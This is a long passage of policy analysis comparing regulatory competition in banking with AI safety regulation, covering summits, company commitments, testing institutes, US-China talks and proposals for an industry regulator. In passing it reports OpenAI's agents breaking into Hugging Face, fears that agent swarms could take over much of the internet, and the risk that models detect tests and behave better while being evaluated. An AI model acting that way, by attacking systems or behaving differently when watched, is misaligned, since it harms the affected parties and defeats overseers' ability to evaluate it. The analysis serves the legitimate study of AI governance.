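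Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and the researchers attribute the difference between the two jurisdictions to the EU's tougher enforcement and its slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. How officials apply a rule can therefore matter to companies as much as its text, as it did for London's banks. Clearer guidance might shorten delays without weakening the law.

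The delays were seldom serious. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model of the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though business customers there could already use the model through their own software. Meta withheld or delayed about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. Delays became rarer over time, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026.

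The study relies on public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for late products. Fortune (2025), for instance, blamed Europe's "stringent legal landscape" for late launches in both the EU and Britain, although Britain had no AI law. The study also compared each market with the United States, so it could not detect a launch that a company had postponed everywhere to satisfy one country.

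American security policy may now be the bigger obstacle to European access. In 2026, export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. The Trump administration also temporarily stopped foreign bodies from testing frontier models, and Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed its tests by October, according to Muncaster. A government that relies on voluntary testing can lose it because of another government's decision.

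The evidence on where developers place staff is anecdotal, and most of it concerns talent and customers. Google kept DeepMind in London after buying it in 2014. OpenAI chose London for its first foreign office in 2023, and opened one in Zurich in late 2024 after hiring three Google DeepMind researchers who worked there. Since the AI Act entered into force, OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced offices in Paris and Munich. Many of these offices mainly serve customers, so they are poor evidence that developers are willing to do research under strict rules.

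Training needs huge amounts of chips and electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. Light federal rules can't be the main reason for the American lead, because Britain and Japan had light rules too. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price difference of 10 pence per kilowatt-hour between two countries comes to £876 million a year. Employing 100 safety compliance staff at £300,000 each would cost £30 million. On these figures, a sensible company would choose the country with cheaper electricity, even if it had to employ the compliance staff there. The comparison would change if a rule stopped a developer from training or releasing its best model for months, but none of these countries' laws has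 done that yet.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York, although New York's legislature had already passed the strict version of the RAISE Act. Building elsewhere would have done little to avoid the act, because it also covered models sold in New York.

Copyright law applies to training, so a developer can sometimes avoid it by training in another country. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, it had to drop its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place there. Yet despite Japan's permissive copyright law, frontier developers have mostly stayed in the United States, where Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. This suggests that legal rules do not strongly influence where developers train.

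## International agreements on AI safety since 2023

Britain wants other governments to agree on common rules before it passes an AI law, so the timing of its law depends on how quickly they can agree. Governments have been meeting about the dangers of advanced AI since November 2023. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights and democracy and sets no tests for dangerous models. The agreements that cover such models are voluntary.

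| | Who joined | Main promise | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | about 20 organisations have reported on it | manage risks and answer a public questionnaire | nobody | none |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | study severe risks together | nobody | none |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | publish a safety framework and hold back models that exceed its limits | each company itself | bad publicity |
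| Network of testing institutes, November 2024 | nine countries and the EU | compare methods of testing | members compare results | none |
| American testing agreements, from August 2024 | five developers | give the government early access to models | a federal testing centre | none |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | about 60 countries, without the US and Britain | make AI inclusive and sustainable | nobody | none |
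| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | more than 80 countries, including the US and China | cooperate voluntarily | nobody | none |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | the G20 | use existing laws before writing new ones | nobody | none |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | the US and China | warn each other of serious AI incidents | not announced | not announced |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | nobody yet | keep AI under human control | independent experts | not announced |

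### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park, where governments declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned a scientific review of the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the two-country example, governments that underestimate the harm choose lax rules even without spillover, and a shared review of the evidence is an inexpensive way to correct the underestimate. It is less useful to a government that accepts the danger but fears a rival more.

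In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out common thresholds for the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous without extra safeguards. One example was a model that gives real help to somebody making a biological weapon. China attended but did not sign. The governments hoped to agree on the thresholds by the next summit, in Paris, but did not.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Britain complained that it didn't adequately address national security or global AI governance. Anthropic called for more urgency and wanted the risks to be a central topic at the next summit.

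India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit and focused on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. Two Indian conglomerates together promised about $210 billion for data centres and related projects. The United States signed the declaration this time, probably because it committed the country to so little.

CSIS describes the summits as shifting from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. The hosts, France and India, wanted data centres, and the summits gave them access to investors. This is a mild form of regulatory competition, since neither country repealed a safety rule to attract investment. But most governments had begun to discuss common thresholds at the summits, and they dropped the subject after Seoul.

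### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at the summit and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris meeting and to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. This promise goes further than California's law, which does not ban the release of dangerous models. But each company sets its own limit, can change that limit, and judges whether it has crossed it.

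Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, so a public deadline seems to have helped. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories of the Seoul promise. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, was on METR's list. California's law and the EU's code of practice now require frameworks from the companies they cover, so the Seoul promise matters most for developers that neither covers.

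In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and published a short one some weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the safety commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them, and the dispute ended there because nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

A company can also weaken its promise without breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a pledge to stop training models whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Governments cannot answer that argument with another voluntary pledge, because each company would still worry that the others weren't keeping theirs.

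### Testing institutes and the G7 questionnaire

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute after the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 they formed an international network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Members run the same tests on the same model and compare the results. Two laboratories can get different scores from one model if they word the questions differently or allow it more attempts, and governments can't enforce a common limit until their measurements agree.

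The network has no power to act on what its members find. Members do not have to stop a release because of a bad result, and they do not check each other's rules as the Basel Committee's peer reviewers do. China is not a member.

Governments have since dropped the word "safety" from most of the names of their AI safety institutes and the network that connects them. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CSIS takes the national renamings as a sign that safety has faded from official language. The work has changed less than the language, at least in Washington, where the centre had testing agreements with two developers before it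 was renamed and now has them with five. The network's neutral name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in it.

In October 2023 the G7 countries published an 11-point code of conduct for AI developers, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme based on it. Developers answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking or grading them. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. Researchers and customers can use the answers to compare what companies claim to do, but a developer with poor practices can choose not to take part.

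### Washington tests models but opposes new rules

According to CSIS, the Trump administration briefly considered restricting the release of advanced AI models in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which such models would reach the public only once they had been "proven safe". The order issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access. The testing centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

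The US government was much firmer with foreigners. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked anyone who was not an American citizen from using Mythos or Anthropic's Fable model, and Anthropic withdrew both. The restriction had evidently eased by the autumn, when British testing resumed. Anthropic released a new version of Fable to the public in November, and in December Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests of an unreleased version of Mythos. The directive shows that Washington can restrict a model within days, but it used that power to keep a capability from other countries rather than to make a developer prove that its model was safe.

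In September the US administration took its case against new AI rules to the G20, which it chaired this year. Before ministers met in North Carolina, a White House official said the aim was to dissuade members from creating new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles, which ask governments to apply existing laws to a new technology and write new ones only for novel problems. China reportedly agreed too (TechRadar, *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*).

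Michael Kratsios, the US president's technology adviser, said that countries adopting the principles did not have to harmonise their laws or regulators, as Gökkoyun (2026) reports in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*. The EU can therefore keep its AI Act. The principles are more likely to affect future laws, because a minister who proposes an AI law must now explain why existing laws are not enough. The Basel banking accords, by contrast, set a minimum that any country could exceed.

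Kratsios reasonably argued that governments need not treat every technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem". Fraud laws, for example, still apply when someone commits fraud with a chatbot. But most countries have no existing law that requires developers to check whether a model can break out of a test environment, so a safety law for frontier models could satisfy the Carolina Principles.

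The administration's other main reason is competition with China. In June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the biggest risk America faced on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

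This is some of the clearest evidence of regulatory competition in the AI cases, because the president cited a rival as his reason for not adding rules. He had also opposed regulation on principle from the start of his term, so the rivalry may have strengthened a view he already held. Company lobbying now explains less than it did. At the G20 meeting, Elon Musk attacked European regulation, but Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked governments to set up safety testing. Three weeks later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared rules.

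### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments agreed in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to dangerous AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

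At their Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Bessent later said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

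When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. This was broader than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent said the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

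The United States and China may have been able to agree to warn each other about runaway models and keep officers in charge of missiles because neither falls behind by doing so. A limit on training or releasing models could make one of them lose its lead, and they have not announced any talks on such a limit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump again opposed global rules, while Xi called for coordination on safety.

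Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but nobody has tested it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of its founders, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", an apparent reference to the American chip controls that Xi wants loosened. China has not said whether it would let foreigners check its developers, so its support for human control commits it to very little.

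### A coalition of democracies or a deal at the G20

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way to slow the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants developers to improve their models more slowly, so that they have time to make each one safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it, but he does not ask them to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

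One proposal begins with evaluators who work inside each developer with much the same access as employees, like the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help to do so, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

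The only step Anthropic is taking alone is letting inspectors in, which is unlikely to put it far behind its competitors. The two-country example predicts this, since a developer that slows down by itself loses business to the others.

Critics such as the Toda Peace Institute object to starting with a club of democracies, arguing that risks on the scale Amodei describes endanger everyone, so governance must extend beyond one coalition. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central role in setting standards. A UN process would be fairer, but it would need the support of governments that have just rejected the idea. Bank capital rules began with an agreement between two governments in 1987, and others joined because they needed access to those two markets. Starting with a coalition,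 as Amodei proposes, therefore looks more workable, but only if the American government wants to lead, which it currently doesn't.

Roytburg reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, raised a different objection at the Security Council. When OpenAI's models attacked his company, the safeguards on American models stopped his staff from using them for defence, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue fears that a few companies and countries will control AI. Rules of the kind Amodei wants could strengthen the richest developers, who can most easily afford extensive testing and inspection.

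Britain is seeking a global AI agreement through the G20. Andy Burnham first offered in September to broker one during Britain's presidency next year (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he set out four aims for the proposed Manchester Compact, according to the Prime Minister's Office. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

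The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers. Burnham has not said who would appoint the independent experts or what would happen to a country that ignored them. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders asked the Financial Stability Board to report on which countries had kept their promises, but Burnham has not yet proposed a similar way to check compliance. The G20 works by consensus, so he needs both Trump and Xi to agree.

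### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July prompted the EU to send developers formal requests for information, Britain's government to move to regulate loss of control through its cybersecurity bill, and California's governor to revive ideas he had vetoed. In Washington, the incident seems to have strengthened the case for an alert channel with China, but it did not end the administration's opposition to binding rules. About six weeks after the break-in became known, American officials were urging the G20 not to regulate AI.

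Burnham's language became stronger in November after an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI had probably helped carry out. The AI Security Institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But he had proposed a G20 agreement two months before the attack, and the attack did not persuade him to legislate at home first.

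Some people in the AI industry changed their minds more than governments did. Amodei writes that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The Hugging Face attack helped change his mind. Euronews reports that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories have also asked the US government to help control the pace of the AI race.

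The incidents did little damage, which may be why governments reacted mainly with warnings, inquiries and tests. Amodei says the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and caused minimal economic harm, but he fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Governments agreed on Basel III only after a banking crisis that had cost them enormous sums, and a loss of the size Amodei fears would be comparable.

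## How far the comparison between banks and AI developers holds

The table answers the same four questions for each of the nine cases.

| Case | Could firms move or withhold the activity? | Did officials cite rivals? | What did governments change? | Main other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London and New York before 2008 | trading yes, mortgages no | yes, in both cities | supervision in London, some listing rules in New York | belief that banks could manage their own risks |
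| Basel I and II | yes, on paper, through conduits | yes, to win a common standard | how banks measured risk | trust in banks' own models |
| Basel III in 2010 | partly | less than before the crisis | raised capital; the EU kept exceptions | fear of another crisis |
| Final part of Basel III | trading yes, mortgages no | yes, in Britain, the EU and Canada | start dates and limits on models | an American election and bank lobbying |
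| Derivatives and money laundering | swaps yes, dollar payments no | yes, to justify rules that reach abroad | tightened rules, enforced them unevenly | clearing saved banks money |
| EU AI Act | models can be withheld, most uses cannot | yes | delayed high-risk rules, kept model rules | unfinished technical standards |
| American states | research yes, sales no | yes, in California | dropped the strictest provisions, passed three laws | a template the industry already accepted |
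| Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and China | offices and data centres yes, customers no | yes, in most | postponed a bill or wrote light duties, except in China | copyright disputes, energy costs, political control |
| International agreements | research could move outside any agreement | yes, the United States cites China | kept promises voluntary | opposition to regulation on principle |

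Officials in nearly every finance case mentioned rival jurisdictions, sometimes to argue for looser rules and sometimes to argue for a common standard, so these mentions alone predict little. The cases are a guide to AI only where AI developers share the features that made competition between jurisdictions harmful or harmless for banks.

### Moving the work and paying for failure

A bank can move a loan to another country by changing which of its offices signs the contract, and the customer may not notice. Most AI laws apply to any company that offers its model in the jurisdiction, so a developer can escape them only by giving up customers there. This makes erosion of safety standards less likely in AI than in banking. Rules about research itself, such as California's proposed limit on AI self-improvement, are an exception because a developer could move the research elsewhere and keep its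 customers.

Tshilidzi Marwala warns in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move to countries with looser rules, but he gives no example of one that has. Models that anyone can download are a harder problem. Thomas accepts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that no blocking technique will keep a determined user from a foreign model, though rules can still apply to the companies that host it or build on it.

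Safety standards are more likely to erode in AI than in banking because of who bears the losses. Banks must hold capital to absorb their losses, but no rule requires AI developers to hold capital against the harm their models might do. Suppose a company worth $400 billion releases a model that causes $1 trillion of damage. Even if courts take everything the company owns, the victims recover at most $400 billion, so the company has little reason to consider the other $600 billion when it decides how much to test.

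Thomas makes the same point in an earlier article, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), and doubts that insurers can fill the gap. The private insurers of American nuclear plants together offer policies of only $500 million, and the government provides another layer above that. Such a policy would cover 0.05% of the damage in the example. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The case may show whether American courts will make a developer pay for what its model does on its own.

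Many of the victims would also live abroad. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if damage were proportional to output, about three-quarters of it would fall on other countries. In the two-country example, the race began once more than a quarter of the damage fell abroad. But a quarter of a very large loss can still exceed what the industry is worth to the country, and a government that expected such a loss would have reason to adopt strict rules even if others did not. As in London before 2008, much depends on whether officials believe the danger is real.

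### Capital ratios and model tests

The Basel Committee can compare countries because their banks report a risk-weighted capital ratio. That ratio can be misleading, since banks' own models have moved it by up to two percentage points. But bad loans eventually cause losses that accountants can measure, and supervisors can also check the leverage ratio, which the models can't change.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". A test no longer separates models once most of them get top marks. Testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and developers keep changing a model after the test. Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch. If a model does something dangerous once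 in 10,000 uses, a tester who tries 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With ten million uses a day, it would happen about 1,000 times.

A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants testers to write their own questions and keep them secret from developers. That would stop a company from training its model on the answers, but not stop the model from detecting the test.

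Safety standards are more likely to erode in AI than in banking, and the erosion is harder to detect, because a government that wants to help its developers can accept an easier test without changing any law, and foreign reviewers would struggle to prove it. The amount of computation used in training, which the EU and three American states already use to decide which models to cover, is the closest thing AI has to a bank's leverage ratio. It is simple and fairly hard to disguise, but it measures size and only roughly tracks danger.

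Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. This is sensible while the science is young, but it resembles the FSA's reliance on banks' internal controls, so inspectors would still need to test the models themselves.

### What firms need from governments

Banks rely on state support. A central bank lends to them in a panic, and deposit insurance discourages customers from withdrawing their money. A bank that moved to a small island to escape capital rules would lose much of that protection. AI developers have no depositors, so in this respect they are freer to move, which makes erosion of safety standards somewhat more likely.

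However, American developers depend on Washington in other ways. After the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and Thomas says informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Developers also need electricity. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a submission in which Anthropic told the White House that an energy shortage might force American developers to move overseas. A government with this much influence over its companies could hold them to strict safety rules if it wanted to.

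The United States and Britain started Basel I, and the United States and China dominate frontier AI. Abiri reports that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. An agreement between two governments should be easier to write than one among a dozen. But the United States and Britain were allies worried about the same Japanese competitors, while the United States and China are worried about each other. Neither can shut the other's developers out of a market they depend on. The American government could trade access to chips for safety rules, but it has kept chips out of the talks. On balance, having only two main countries makes erosion more likely, because the others can't easily make up for the lack of an agreement between them.

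### Survivable crises and national security

Bank supervisors learned from failures that were expensive but survivable, from Herstatt to the 2008 crisis. In AI, the Hugging Face break-in was a minor warning, and the White House took a small step in response. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

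If a larger accident happens and countries recover from it, AI rules may develop as bank rules did. But if a model helped somebody start a severe pandemic, countries might not get a comparable chance to learn. Until something serious happens, officials who want strict rules have little damage to point to, which makes erosion of safety standards more likely.

The greatest difference is that governments see AI as a weapon against their rivals. Ministers wanted successful banks, but nobody thought losing derivatives business to London would make a country more likely to lose a war. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and Xi Jinping, who told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Abiri argues that in this rivalry, leniency starts to look like the only patriotic choice. According to CFR's *Five Ways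 to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, the White House's AI task force, launched in October, is supposed to keep America ahead as well as protect the public.

The fear of losing to an enemy makes erosion of safety standards much more likely in AI than in banking, because a finance minister can estimate the cost of lost banking jobs but not of such a defeat. The same fear has led governments to impose strict chip controls, but these do little for people harmed by American models.

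### Borrowing from Basel

In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, called for a coordinated global response to AI. As Prakash (2024) reports in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*, he thought it "really remarkable" that financial supervisors were still cooperating, and suggested that other fields could learn from them. Later delays to Basel III suggest that this cooperation depended on a fear of banking crises that was already fading.

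The Basel Committee remains an obvious model for an AI standard-setter. It began with a few countries that held most of the world's banking capital, wrote a crude standard and revised it. It consulted so widely that more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted its rules to some degree. Its members agreed on what they wanted to prevent because banking crises were familiar. Governments have no such shared picture of an AI disaster, and some worry more about discrimination or falling behind.

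The bigger objection is that AI changes much faster than the Basel Committee worked. The Committee was founded in 1974 and took fourteen years to approve its first capital standard, in 1988. Fourteen years ago, the release of ChatGPT was still a decade away. An AI committee would have to publish rough rules early and revise them within months, and governments could not rely on it to restrain developers in the meantime.

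Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies on bodies such as the Basel Committee, FATF and the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests borrowing separate functions from several institutions instead of copying one. Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in how it is governed, but the finance cases support the idea. Basel is a good example of how to write a common standard, and FATF of how to put pressure on countries that ignore one.

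Marwala also cites Basel as a precedent. He wants developers to keep "governance passports", which are auditable records of how they trained and tested a model. He wants governments to accept one another's safety certificates as well. Accepting them would spare companies repeated tests, but the weakest certifier's mistakes would then affect other countries too, as happened when French regulators accepted the oversight of AIG's American supervisor.

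### An industry-funded regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it and must belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, Google endorsed the structure in June, and Hassabis published his own version in July. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States.

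Compulsory membership is the best part of the idea, because brokers can't shop for a lenient supervisor as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007. A law could also let AI companies agree on safety standards without breaching competition rules. A body funded by the industry could pay engineers about $1 million a year, Thomas's benchmark for good ones. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, thinks strict American tests could become the world's standard in practice, just as many countries' drug regulators already rely on American approvals.

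The main objection is that the body would live on money from the companies it judged. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. FINRA's own record is mixed. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA put no firm on its list of high-risk brokers in the first year it had the power, although at least 13 seemed to belong there. (SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has a reason to look for faults.)

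Thomas proposes giving independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and letting a government agency write a rule if the body fails to. This would help, but an AI body might have only a dozen member companies, each far more powerful than a typical broker.

It would do less about rivalry between governments. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to distrust an American industry body, and would reserve seats on it for allies. Kahn points out that a government building a model for its own military doesn't need American customers, so a rule about sales would not constrain that government. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This would be equivalence again, with the added difficulty that there is no agreed way to compare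 the tests.

Others want more compulsion. Amodei prefers a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for starting with volunteers but wants a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Neither such an agency nor such a plan exists yet. The Trump administration drafted an order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

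### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose governments enforce common standards on their own developers. National regulators would still inspect the companies. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.

A ban on imports made with uncertified AI models would resemble FATF's lists, and it would add the market-access charge that makes strict rules worthwhile in the two-country example. It would also suit a world in which many countries might one day train dangerous models, because a newcomer with lax rules would lose exports. But customs officers can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, so the ban would be either easy to evade or so broad that it amounted to a trade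 war.

The organisation would also struggle to discipline the countries that matter most. FATF never put the United States on its grey list, and few governments would stop buying Chinese goods because China lacked an AI certificate. Certification would work best on smaller countries after the United States and China had agreed to it, but it would do little to bring about that agreement.

### Fragmented rules

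Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that such an agreement is likely soon. They model AI regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or look for a way around the rule. The government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law, for example to foreign companies whose products affect its citizens. A company that still objects can leave the market.

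The model allows four outcomes when many governments act at once. National rules can differ without much trouble, governments can harmonise them, one large market can set the standard for everyone, or the rules can diverge so far that companies must build separate products or abandon some countries. Governments face a trade-off, because laws that stop companies from exploiting differences between national rules also make it harder to serve every market with one product. The published article, *AI regulation* (2025), predicts pressure for agreements among clubs of like-minded countries, but also that conflicting interests will push towards isolation.

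Lancieri and colleagues predict "strategic fragmentation", in which governments guard their independence over areas such as computing infrastructure and training data and cooperate only where it benefits them. American export controls and the narrow US-China incident channel fit this prediction, but safety rules for frontier models fit it less well. The safety frameworks expected under the American state laws and the EU's code are similar, and training is so expensive that developers still sell much the same models in most markets.

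They also fear that rules will become uniform because companies persuade governments everywhere to adopt the ones that suit them. They say technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which polices many of them for the whole EU. Under the AI Act, the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer can't choose a friendly national regulator. But three state laws mostly require what leading developers already do, which is closer to the uniformity they fear than to fragmentation.

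### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

Abiri disputes the belief that a country gains security by dropping safety rules so that its developers can win. He rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow developers substantially, and that arriving first adds more security than careless release takes away.

In a ranking based on users' votes, the best American chatbot's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, despite America's greater resources. In July 2026 Kahn described Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the top American models. Abiri argues that if rivals catch up within months, racing gives them the same dangerous abilities sooner and leaves everyone with fewer safeguards.

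His evidence that rules need not slow an industry is weaker. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process in 1992 and later years. This shows that a regulator works faster with enough staff and fixed deadlines, but not that drugs reach patients sooner with a review than without one.

Abiri's figures on the shrinking lead can also support the other side, since each month of delay matters more when the lead is short. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. Chinese regulators held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months for a security assessment, and a similar delay would use up the whole lead. The 30-day review that Hassabis proposes would use a sixth of it, or less if the developer's own tests ran at the same time. Six months could matter for a model like Mythos, because the country that has it first can repair its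 software before others can attack it. The case for regulation is therefore much stronger for a quick, well-staffed review than for an open-ended one.

Who suffers the harm also matters. If an American model helps criminals defraud Americans, strict rules benefit the United States whatever China does, and Abiri's advice to stop racing is sound. If the danger is a pandemic that someone could start using either country's models, American restraint removes only part of the danger. A government in that position has good reason to seek similar restraint from its rival, though it still gains something by making its own models safer.
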